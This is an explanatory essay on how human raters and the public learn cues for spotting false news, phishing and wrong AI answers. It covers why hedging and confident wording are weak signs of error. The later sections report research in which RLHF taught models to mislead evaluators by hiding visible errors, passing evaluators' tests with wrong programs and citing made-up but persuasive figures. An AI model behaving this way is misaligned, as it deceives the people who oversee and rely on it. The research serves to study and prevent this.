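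The choice of test items can create the same illusion. In the largest study, with 13,564 players of *Bad News*, the AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91. But players rated only five items: three false ones that the researchers had invented and two true ones about major news events. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that the true items were so obviously reliable that greater suspicion hardly changed how players rated them, while the false ones were ambiguous enough for players to change their minds. A test of AI raters would have the same flaw if its right answers were much easier to judge than its wrong ones.

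Four teams later repeated one of the *Bad News* experiments with more true tweets. Players believed false tweets less after the game, but their belief in true tweets fell as much or nearly as much. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* explains that suspicion alone can make the game appear to work if false tweets look true at first and true ones already look doubtful. The proportion of false items may also matter. The paper cites evidence that *Bad News* increased trust in true items when half the items were true, but not when most were false.

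One study in India had found that people were better at telling real news from false after playing *Bad News*. *Re-examining the bad news game* repeated the study but varied which headlines people saw before and after the game, so that an easier second set could not be mistaken for learning. Players did not get better at telling real news from false, and they did not become significantly more suspicious overall, so the games don't always increase suspicion.

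It isn't clear how players' thinking changes when they become more suspicious. They may see as much evidence of truth in a story as before but need more before they believe it, or they may see less evidence of truth in every story. Both changes produce the same ratings, so Modirrousta-Galian and Higham could not tell them apart. In one experiment, players were still more suspicious 13 weeks later, but they had taken several tests in the meantime. In another experiment with less testing, the effect had disappeared after nine weeks.

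### Adding feedback to the games

Researchers who had worked on the original studies responded by adding a short exercise to the games. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024), players judged a few headlines after the game and found out whether they had been right. Players of *Harmony Square* who called a real headline misleading saw a warning against being too sceptical, along with the reminder that "sometimes a headline is just a headline".

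The table shows how average ratings on the seven-point scale changed in the online versions of the two games, for headlines that were not in the exercise.

| Game | False news | Real news | Gap between real and false |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmony Square*, no feedback | −0.38 | −0.36 | +0.02 |
| *Harmony Square*, feedback | −0.19 | +0.77 | +0.96 |
| *Bad News*, no feedback | −0.37 | −0.27 | +0.10 |
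| *Bad News*, feedback | −0.26 | +0.20 | +0.46 |

Without feedback, both games reduced trust in real news as well as false, much as the critics had argued. With feedback, players trusted real news more than they had before playing, and this accounts for most or all of the difference between the two versions. Players who got feedback lowered their ratings of false news by less than those who got none.

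Leder and colleagues also analysed these experiments with signal detection methods. With feedback, the AUC rose by 0.39 standard deviations in *Harmony Square* but only by 0.06 to 0.19 in three experiments with *Bad News*, one of which found no significant gain. The researchers did not randomly assign players to play with or without the feedback exercise, and they collected the two sets of data at different times, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

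Two further experiments did assign people at random, and tested them a week later on headlines that were not in the feedback exercise. In the first, with 191 people, those who received feedback rated false news lower and real news higher than those who had only played *Bad News*. The second, with just over 300 people in the UK, compared several kinds of feedback. One group learned only whether each rating was right or wrong. Another also had to name the technique behind each item and could reread what the game had taught about it.

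The simpler feedback worked better. People who learned whether they were right lowered their ratings of false news by 0.35 standard deviations more than people who had only played the game. For those who also named the technique, the extra drop was 0.21, which was not clearly different from zero. Leder and colleagues suggest that trying to name the technique may have distracted this group from judging reliability. Error training may have distracted managers similarly.

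None of the six experiments tested feedback without a game, so they can't show how much the game contributed. They also tested people on posts and headlines like those in the exercise, so the results show that feedback helped with new examples of a familiar kind. The invented rater's course would have shown the same thing if it had ended with a test on new checkable answers.

### How much does a stricter criterion matter?

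Leder and colleagues doubt that the loss of trust in real news does much harm. Someone who rates a true headline 6 out of 7 instead of 6.5 still thinks it is very reliable. The researchers cite a study in which some interventions led people to question particular headlines but did not reduce their trust in the media or institutions. In British data, belief in false news was linked to lower regional COVID-19 vaccination rates, but belief in real news showed no such link.

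Modirrousta-Galian and Higham are more worried about people rejecting the truth. Someone who disbelieves good evidence about vaccines may refuse vaccination, which in their view is worse than someone believing that phone masts cause COVID-19. The disagreement is partly about which mistake does more harm, which can't be settled by signal detection theory. An AI developer faces the same question when raters become stricter, because each right answer they reject trains the model to avoid similar answers.

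### Two large analyses that disagree

Two larger analyses of individual experiments have since reached opposite conclusions. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable information from misinformation without making them more suspicious or more credulous.

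The preprint *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combined 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. (*Prebunking* means warning people about misinformation before they encounter it.) Inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter but did not improve discrimination. Feedback had no significant effect on either, contrary to Leder and colleagues' results. Only paying people for accuracy improved discrimination without changing the criterion, which suggests that some people could already tell true news from false but had not been trying hard enough.

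With samples this large, chance probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. The choice of experiments may matter more. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Stafford praises the rigour of Simchon and colleagues' analysis but notes that all the data came from the research group's own studies. If those studies share a flaw, combining 33 of them will not remove it. His example is false items with clear but unrealistic signs of being false, which people could learn to recognise without getting better at judging real news. An independent study he cites found that people became more sceptical but no better at telling true items from false ones.

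His example describes cue learning, which signal detection analysis can't rule out. In the largest *Bad News* study, the researchers wrote false items to illustrate techniques from the game. The techniques therefore have high cue validity by design, and a player who learned only the list of techniques would show a real rise in AUC. To show that players had learned more than the list, a test would need false stories that use none of the techniques and true stories that use several.

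Leder and colleagues report that an earlier study gave a separately developed test of eight headlines to players of *Bad News* without feedback and found no significant improvement. When they used the same test with feedback, the gap between ratings of real and false headlines widened by 0.37 points, but the AUC did not rise significantly.

### Judging a website without leaving it

Checklists for judging websites are older than the games, and many schools and libraries have taught them. A typical checklist has students check the address, the date, the author's credentials and the contact details, and look for typing errors. A web address ending in .org often counts in a site's favour.

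A careless or amateurish site may well fail such a checklist. But people who want to deceive control everything on their own pages, so they can register a .org address, list a telephone number and hire a proofreader. The checklist then misleads the reader, because a well-funded lobby group may pass it more easily than an honest volunteer with an old website.

In *Educating for Misunderstanding* (2020), Sam Wineburg, Joel Breakstone and colleagues asked 263 students at an American state university to evaluate online sources and let them search the web freely. More than two thirds failed to recognise that a news story came from a satirical site. More than nine in ten did not discover that a public relations firm was behind a site that claimed to offer nonpartisan research. Many had stayed on the page and relied on features that checklists recommend, such as the .org address.

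*Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019) found that professional fact checkers evaluate websites differently from historians and students. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten fact checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates think aloud as they evaluated live websites. In one task, participants compared the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, with the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that had broken away from it over adoption by same-sex couples. Both groups had official-sounding names and professional-looking websites.

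Historians and students often read the pages closely and trusted their logos and web addresses. The fact checkers glanced at a page, left it and opened new tabs to find out what others said about the organisation behind it. Wineburg and McGrew call this *lateral reading*. The fact checkers reached better-supported conclusions in a fraction of the time. The historians evaluate sources for a living, but they had developed that skill on documents, and it did not transfer well to the web.

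Classroom trials suggest that lateral reading can be taught, which a comparison of experts and students can't show. In *Improving University Students' Web Savvy* (2019), McGrew and colleagues gave some classes two lessons on fact checkers' methods, and these students were more likely to improve than students in other classes. In a larger trial, *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues trained teachers in an urban school district to give six 50-minute lessons. Among 499 high-school students, those who took the lessons improved significantly more at judging online sources than those in matched classes without them.

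Neither trial measured d′. The tests scored how well students evaluated a source and explained their reasoning, so some of the gain may have come from greater suspicion or from learning what a good explanation should mention. The larger trial matched classes instead of assigning them at random. Still, lateral reading is a procedure that students can use on websites that look nothing like those in the lessons.

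### Phishing tests at work

Scammers use *phishing* emails, which appear to come from a trusted sender, to get passwords or money. Employers often train their staff by sending harmless imitations, and anyone who clicks the link sees a page explaining which signs they missed. Staff therefore get feedback soon after a mistake, in the setting where they will need the lesson.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Grant Ho and colleagues tested this method on more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation. They ran ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months and randomly assigned employees to different kinds of training or to none. Trained employees failed the tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Employees who had recently taken the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long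 before.

The content of the email mattered far more than the training. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about updating an Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. An employee who resists the first kind of email may still fall for the second.

About three quarters of employees' visits to the training page lasted a minute or less. Employees who completed an interactive version were less likely to fail later tests, but people who finish a course may be more careful to begin with. With some of the non-interactive material, employees who completed more sessions were more likely to fail later tests.

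Daniele Lain and colleagues had already found something similar in *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), a 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees at one company. Showing people a training page after they clicked on a simulated phishing email did not make them more resistant to phishing, and it may have made them more vulnerable. The researchers suggested that the page gave employees a false sense of security.

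Click rates count how often people fall for scam emails, but not how often they reject genuine ones. An employee who stopped opening links would score perfectly while ignoring invoices and messages from colleagues. Training changed click rates so little in Ho and colleagues' trial that it can't have made employees much more suspicious or much better at telling scams from genuine emails. If a course did lower click rates, a test would have to include genuine emails to show which of the two it had taught.

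In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave AI assistants false notices that asked them to make payments, disclose passwords or change arrangements, along with legitimate versions of the same notices. A simple warning reduced the share of false notices that Google's Gemini-3.6-Flash acted on from 29% to 7%, but it also reduced the share of legitimate ones from 89% to 48%. If a refusal to act on a false notice counts as a hit, d′ (a measure of how well the model distinguished false notices from legitimate ones) fell from about 1.8 to 1.4.

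### Scam emails without spelling mistakes

Older advice on phishing was to look for bad spelling and clumsy grammar. Language models write fluently, so this advice no longer works well against scammers who use them.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Fred Heiding and colleagues (2024) tested how well phishing emails written by a language model work by sending emails to 101 participants in four groups. Of those who received ordinary phishing emails, 12% clicked on the link. The rate was 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for emails written by the model, and 56% when a person checked and improved the model's work.

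The experiment shows that emails from a model can be as persuasive as those from an expert, and that correct spelling is no sign that either kind is safe. But the gap between 12% and 54% doesn't measure how useful spelling mistakes are as a cue, because the more successful emails were also tailored to their recipients. The rates are also imprecise because each group had so few people, and the experiment didn't compare people who had been taught to look for spelling mistakes with people who had not.

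Correct spelling could even become a sign of a scam, because colleagues who write in a hurry make typing errors and language models rarely do. Correct grammar became a sign of machine-written articles in a similar way.

### Checks that rely on outside evidence

Lateral reading has an equivalent for email. An employee who receives a request to change a supplier's bank details can ring the supplier on a number already on file. This check doesn't rely on anything in the email, so it works whether or not the email contains spelling mistakes, even if the scammer knows about it.

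Teaching people to look for spelling mistakes in scam emails was only useful while scammers wrote badly. Website checklists lose their value when a site's creators know what readers look for. It is still uncertain how well learning the techniques in *Bad News* helps people spot false news that doesn't use them. Lateral reading seems most likely to work on new material, but its trials were smaller than those of the games and did not show whether people got better at telling true from false or just became more suspicious of everything.

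Raters of AI answers can use part of the method. If an answer cites an unfamiliar institute, a rater can look up who runs it, and if it quotes a study, she can check whether the study exists and supports the claim. Looking up the publisher is often the quickest way to check a website, but it is less useful for AI answers. The same model writes both right and wrong answers, so she can't judge from its reputation whether a particular answer is right.

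She also needs independent evidence to check the answer against. For a claim about a drug's side effects, she may find a medical agency's assessment. For a new argument that a particular merger will pay off, she can check the companies' accounts, but she may find nothing outside the answer to help her judge whether the conclusion follows from them.

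## Confident wording and hedging as signs of a wrong answer

A rater who finds no outside evidence about an answer can still notice how sure it sounds. The answer may contain a *hedge*, a word or phrase such as "I think" or "possibly" that signals doubt, or it may state the same claim as plain fact. Because every answer has a tone, a rater who learns a rule about tone on checkable items can apply it to open-ended ones more easily than a rule about false citations. The tone rule will help her only if models hedge more often when they are wrong.

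### How people read a model's confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell from a model's explanation whether its answer is right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Most of them knew too little about the exam subjects to work out the answers themselves.

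The researchers compared these estimates with each model's internal confidence, the probability the model assigned to its answer, which users normally don't see. Internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing. People who read the explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence therefore contained information about their errors that their wording did not convey.

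Another 179 people read explanations that the models wrote on request, in three lengths and with three levels of confidence. They trusted "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least, even though the phrases carried no information about which answers were right, because each question appeared about equally often with each phrase.

Longer explanations also made people more confident in the answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", and a statistical comparison moderately favoured no difference. People therefore believed more answers, right or wrong, which is the opposite of blanket suspicion. This matters for open-ended items, where answers tend to be long.

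People may rely more on how an answer is presented when the material is difficult. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate AI answers in three rounds, and found that participants relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. The evaluation forms also changed between rounds, so the tasks may not be the only cause.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked people whether they would rely on a model's answer or look it up, which measures willingness to act on an answer rather than trust in it. They recruited 45 bilingual people each for French, German and Japanese, and gave each person 30 hard geography questions in that language and 30 in English. Participants saw only the opening words of each answer, such as "I think it's...", so they could judge only by the question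 and the phrase.

Participants relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge so often that a hedge may be weaker evidence of doubt, and the participants seem to have allowed for this.

Rathi and colleagues estimated the risk of relying on a wrong answer by multiplying each reliance rate by the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong. This gives 7% in English and 12% in Japanese for GPT-4o, and 25% and 55% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The calculation combines errors on exam questions with reliance on geography questions, so nobody observed these rates. It is also not clear that people relied on GPT-4o's wording too much, since 89% of its strongly worded English answers were right.

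### How often wrong answers carry a hedge

The models in that experiment expressed certainty or doubt because the researchers' prompts told them to. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured how often models hedge without being told to. In May 2026 they put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each question had a complete version and a version with a key detail missing. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became one about which tribe "this chief" led.

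The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The difference, 13.6 percentage points, is the cue validity of a hedge, compared with 75 points for slips in the invented practice set. If half the answers in a set were wrong, a rater who rejected hedged answers and accepted the rest would be right about 57% of the time and would accept three quarters of the wrong answers.

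Only 2.1% of all wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely", so a rater who looks only for such words will miss nearly every error. Another 73.2% fell into a middle category of plain statements and mild qualifications such as "likely".

The table works out the validity of "hedged means wrong" for each form of the questions.

| Questions | Wrong answers hedged | Right answers hedged | Cue validity | d′ |
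|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 22.3% | 8.2% | 14.1 points | about 0.6 |
| Key detail missing | 27.3% | 16.4% | 10.9 points | about 0.4 |
| All | 24.7% | 11.1% | 13.6 points | about 0.5 |

When the detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and 52% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39% of answers to complete questions. The cue was, if anything, slightly weaker on the incomplete questions, where a rater needed it more.

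Google's Gemma 4 31B hedged 39% of its wrong answers, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super hedged less than 18%. If both hedged 11% of their right answers, the cue validity of hedging would be 28 points for Gemma and 6 for Nemotron.

These figures assume that a rater can recognise a hedge, which is harder than it sounds. The two researchers who scored the answers agreed only moderately about the wording at first (0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but agreed completely after rereading the definitions and scoring it again. A contractor in a hurry would probably be less consistent.

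### Same phrase, different model

The link between strong wording and error also varies by model. The next table uses Rathi and colleagues' English results to compare each model's overall error rate with its error rate when it used strong wording.

| Model | Wrong overall | Wrong when strongly worded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 38% |

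Strong wording was a modest sign that GPT-4o was right, but it was almost useless for judging whether the two Llama models were right or wrong. GPT-4o used strong wording in 42% of its English answers, which works out to about 25% of its wrong answers and 46% of its right ones. The cue "confident means wrong" therefore had a validity of roughly −21 points for GPT-4o.

*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that, even for one model, the ranking of confidence expressions by accuracy is not consistent across datasets. An expression that accompanies more accurate answers than another on one dataset may accompany less accurate answers on the next. A rater could therefore learn a correct ranking in training and find it wrong on her next batch of work.

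Harder questions don't reliably make models sound less sure either. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write out long working before they answer. An AI judge scored how decisive each step of this working sounded, from 0 to 1. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 64% of a set of reasoning puzzles but only 6% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. Its working scored 0.67 for decisiveness on the puzzles and 0.68 on the exam. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, fell from 65% to 11% accuracy, while its decisiveness stayed at about 0.54.

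These scores are averages over whole datasets, and they describe the working, not the final answers. Within each dataset, wrong answers may still have sounded less sure than right ones. But anyone who took the firm tone of the working as a sign that the model could answer a question would have been badly misled.

### Two lessons from one practice set

Suppose a rater practises on 100 wrong answers, 25 of them hedged, and 100 right answers, 11 of them hedged, which are about the rates that Sadi and colleagues found. When she rejects a hedged answer, her trainer tells her she was correct 25 times out of 36, or 69% of the time, so she learns to treat hedged answers as wrong.

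A colleague with the same practice set may learn the reverse, that confident answers are wrong. He accepts most of the unhedged answers, and 75 of them turn out to be wrong. He may remember these mistakes better than the 89 unhedged answers that were right. If he now rejects every unhedged answer, he catches 75% of the wrong answers but also rejects 89% of the right ones, and his accuracy is 43%.

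The trainer can make either lesson more likely. For example, a trainer who wants to teach vigilance might fill the practice set with confident errors that have fooled people before. In that set, "confident means wrong" could be a valid cue, and accurate feedback would reinforce the colleague's use of it.

A faulty answer key can teach raters to treat hedging as a sign of a wrong answer. Sadi and colleagues found that both of their scorers had marked many replies as incorrect when the model had only asked for a missing detail. In one such reply, the model began by saying it was not clear which team the user meant. Each scorer had judged 19 of these replies and marked all 19 wrong. The researchers later reclassified 247 requests for clarification and refusals as abstentions. A rater who practised with the uncorrected key would have learned to associate "I'm not sure" with errors, even though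 asking was the most sensible thing the model could do in those cases.

### What each lesson would reward

In RLHF, raters' rules about wording affect the language model as well as their verdicts. Suppose a rater compares two answers that make the same case for a merger, except that one adds that the sales forecast is uncertain. If she believes that hedged answers are wrong, she prefers the other, and the reward model learns to score hedged answers lower. She can't check whether the merger will pay off, so the reward model can't learn from her verdicts to reduce the penalty when the doubt is justified. Leaving out the hedge raises the language model's score by the same amount whether it has a 95% or a 55% chance of being right, so it learns to sound confident even when it is unsure.

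Her colleague instead adds h to an answer's score when it contains a hedge. A correct answer that states its conclusion plainly then loses to the same answer with a hedge added, and may lose to a hedged answer that is wrong. The language model learns to express doubt about everything, even settled facts such as the boiling point of ethanol.

If training continues far enough, almost no answers contain a hedge under the first rule, and almost all do under the second. In either case, hedges are equally common in right and wrong answers, so the cue that both rules depend on has zero validity. Users also can no longer tell which claims the model has reason to doubt.

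It is less certain that raters caused the overconfidence of existing models. Rathi and colleagues cite a suggestion by Kaitlyn Zhou and others that it comes partly from preference training, because people prefer answers that sound certain, and partly from the text that models first learn from. Rathi and colleagues did not test this in their own experiment. Sadi and colleagues cite a possible explanation by Kalai and others that does not involve raters. If a test gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, a model scores highest by always guessing.

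### Telling people that models make mistakes

Many AI products carry a general warning, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", and a trainer could easily give raters the same message in a sentence. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on what makes people question false answers from AI systems and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects.

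In one of these experiments, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses, and only some saw the warning. The warning did not change how far they followed the advice. If it had made them stricter in general, they should have followed less advice, so their threshold for accepting it probably didn't change much. But the overall rate at which they took advice can't show whether they became better at telling good advice from bad. In another experiment, messages about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

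Personal experience of errors may have more effect than a warning. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about how AI errors had affected their trust. About 49% reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a significant loss. One person came to suspect all of AI's answers after seeing a single example of an error in the survey, writing that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure".

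Another participant reported trusting the answers completely when a mistake would not matter, but only 70% to 80% when the information had to be correct. In signal detection terms, this person's criterion depended on the stakes. Ryser and colleagues see such replies as evidence that people adjust their trust to the context instead of losing it altogether. However, the survey relied on self-reports and did not measure whether people caught more errors.

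Blanchard and colleagues found more promise in telling people where a system tends to fail. In an experiment with three kinds of task, such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately. But these descriptions are also lists of cues, so they can only help where the model still fails in those ways. The review also found that citing sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

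### When tone is worth heeding

UK AISI points out that tone can help people judge an expert. There is also good evidence that wording reveals knowledge when people write for themselves. In *How experts and novices judge other people’s knowledgeability from language use* (Bower, Han and colleagues, 2024), 100 people took quizzes on subjects such as basketball and classic rock, and described pictures related to those subjects. Another 160 people read pairs of descriptions and guessed which writer had scored higher.

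Readers were right 65% of the time from one description and 74% from twelve, which is close to the best anyone could do. Even someone who knew the writers' scores on half the quiz could have predicted the winner of the other half only 79% of the time. The readers relied on specific detail, which was a valid cue, since writers who scored above 90% made about three times as many specific statements as those who scored below 50%.

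However, readers who knew little about a subject also gave writers credit for specific statements that were false. This did little harm because only 14% of the specific statements were false. Bower and colleagues warn that fluency and detail are likely to mislead people about text from AI systems, which often contains unsupported statements.

A model's tone could still be useful if its wording followed some internal signal of its own errors. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this with data from their second experiment by keeping only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when confidence was low. On these, people were significantly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. According to UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers believes that developers can train models to give explanations that match their confidence in this way.

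The matched wording did not help people choose better answers to the multiple-choice questions. People who knew that the model was probably wrong still had to work out which of the other options was right. A rater who only accepts or rejects an answer would not face this problem, so matched wording might help her more.

Training can tie wording to confidence when there is an answer key. Suppose that a plain right answer earns 1 point, a plain wrong answer loses 2, and a hedged answer scores 0. A model with a probability p of being right expects a plain answer to earn

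p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

This is positive only when p is greater than two thirds, so the model does best by hedging whenever it is less sure than that. A rater could then treat a hedge as real evidence of doubt.

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so raters' approval replaces points as the reward. If raters favour unhedged answers, the model does best by never hedging, whatever the value of p, and the threshold disappears. A model that learned to hedge honestly on checkable questions might also do so on open-ended ones, but training for approval would discourage this.

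It is also unclear which estimate of a model's internal confidence its wording should match. Gani and colleagues estimated confidence from models' internal activity, from the probabilities of the words they chose, and from how consistently they repeated a step. These estimates often differed for the same piece of reasoning. Training models to reason did not by itself bring their wording closer to any of the three estimates.

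UK AISI asks whether *interpretability tools*, which examine a model's internal workings, could provide the signals that tone provides in human experts. A developer could display a reading from these tools beside each answer. The model could not change the reading just by wording its answer more firmly. But if raters approved answers with high readings more often, and the developer trained the model on their verdicts, the model would be rewarded for producing high readings, whether or not its answers were right.

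## When models stop making the errors raters look for

A model that learns to stop hedging sounds more confident without being right more often. Other signs of error can disappear too. If raters reject answers with arithmetic errors, a model trained on their judgments can learn to get the arithmetic right and still reach the same wrong conclusions. Some signs of machine-written text faded between GPT-2 and GPT-3 because the newer model wrote better, but when a model is trained on raters' judgments, their rejections determine which signs it drops.

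The rater in the worked example went wrong because she moved from checkable questions to open-ended ones. Training a model on her verdicts could mislead her even if she kept judging the same kind of question.

### How rejecting a cue removes it

Suppose a developer trains a model on this rater's verdicts. Before training, the model answers 1,000 checkable questions like those in her practice set and gets 500 wrong. Slips appear in 400 of the wrong answers and 25 of the right ones, and she rejects every answer that contains one. The reward model learns to give such answers low scores, so the language model learns to check its sums and leave out doubtful citations. Slips now appear in only 1% of its right answers and 1% of its wrong ones. But the wrong answers also had deeper faults, such as a misread question, so the model still gets half the questions wrong.

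| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong answers with a slip | 400 | 5 |
| Right answers with a slip | 25 | 5 |
| Answers the rater accepts | 575 | 990 |
| Wrong answers the rater accepts | 100 | 495 |
| Rater's d′ | about 2.5 | 0 |

The developer sees the approval rate rise from 57.5% to 99% and may conclude that the model has improved. The rater is as strict as before and still rejects every slip she sees, but the wrong answers now look like the right ones. A reward model that penalises only slips gives a wrong answer without a slip the same score as a right answer, so this training doesn't reward the model for being right.

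Sometimes the slip itself makes the answer wrong, and correcting it helps. Suppose correcting the slips turns 150 of the wrong answers into right ones. The model now gets 35% of the questions wrong instead of 50%. But the rater accepts about 347 of the 350 remaining wrong answers (99%), up from 100 wrong answers before. Wrong answers rise from 17% to 35% of those she approves.

If the trainer tested her again on the old practice set, she would still score 87.5%. The trainer would find the problem only by testing her on marked answers from the new model.

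### Wrong answers before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model for approval makes its errors harder for people to recognise. They presented the work at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

In one task, a model answered questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). It chose between two options and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question to consult the passage and decide which option was right. In the other task, a model wrote short programs to solve coding puzzles, and ten students had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct. They could run each program on tests they wrote themselves. A program counted as correct only if it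 passed every test supplied with the puzzle, 34 on average.

The evaluators had some practice but no course in spotting errors. The researchers first hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, and had each judge ten examples to learn the interface. They dropped people who were careless, cheated, scored very badly or agreed blindly with the model. Those who stayed earned more for correct verdicts, such as $3 instead of $1.50 on a reading question.

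The researchers used two small models, Meta's Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming. They trained one version of the reading model with a task-specific reward model, itself trained on people's verdicts about similar answers and arguments. They trained the other version with a general reward model, trained on user preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.

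The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each puzzle. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as closely as those verdicts did with one another (0.63).

For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions and had evaluators judge answers the model gave before and after training, without telling them which were which.

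| Set-up | False acceptance before | False acceptance after | Mistaken verdicts before | Mistaken verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After the models were trained, evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models' accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators judged answers worse than chance. If about half of that model's answers were correct, evaluators accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, so d′ was below zero.

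Lack of effort doesn't explain the change. Reading evaluators used the full three minutes before and after the model's training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after the training, so a few gullible people don't explain the change either. But the programming result comes from only ten students and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

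The researchers also trained models on true correctness instead of a stand-in for people's approval. These models became more accurate, and false acceptance rose much less. This suggests that reinforcement learning made errors more convincing here, though it doesn't have to, because wrong answers that looked right earned the same reward as right ones.

### Which errors disappeared

Evaluators of programs often began by looking for lines that would fail in unusual cases, such as one that reads past the end of a list. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model made fewer of these easily spotted errors, although their paper illustrates the change with examples and doesn't count the errors. Something similar happened to the slips in the invented example.

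The wrong programs also got better at passing the evaluators' tests. Before training, they typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterwards some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. For one puzzle, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, and evaluators could easily find the mistake because it was in a short, separate function. The trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests, but its tangled loops passed every test the evaluators tried. Across the wrong programs, the researchers measured fewer short, separate functions and more complicated structure after training.

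In the reading task, the untrained model's arguments sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were consistent. Both models' arguments included made-up evidence, but the trained model's was more persuasive. In one case, its argument for a wrong answer included official-looking quotations full of economic figures, and an evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree.

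The researchers also tried a *probe*, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, but it was not much better than guessing on the model trained for approval. In earlier research, a probe had almost perfectly detected flawed code (an AUC of 0.993) from a model deliberately trained to write it.

### Stories cut short

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training code may explain much of the result. They agree that training for approval can reward a model for misleading people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how much ordinary RLHF does so.

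The code cut each story to 482 tokens before passing it to the model. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the story. When the critics reran the original training, the model chose the same option about 98% of the time.

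Chandna and colleagues then repaired the version with the general reward. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the language model reason before choosing an option. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed at about 50%.

The critics blame the missing text for the original result, but another of their runs suggests it was not the only cause. They kept the newer model and the new instructions but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new instructions must also have made a difference.

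They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether evaluators would catch the wrong answers that the repaired model still gives. Higher accuracy doesn't show that they would, because when correcting slips made the invented model more accurate, the rater accepted almost all of the wrong answers that remained.

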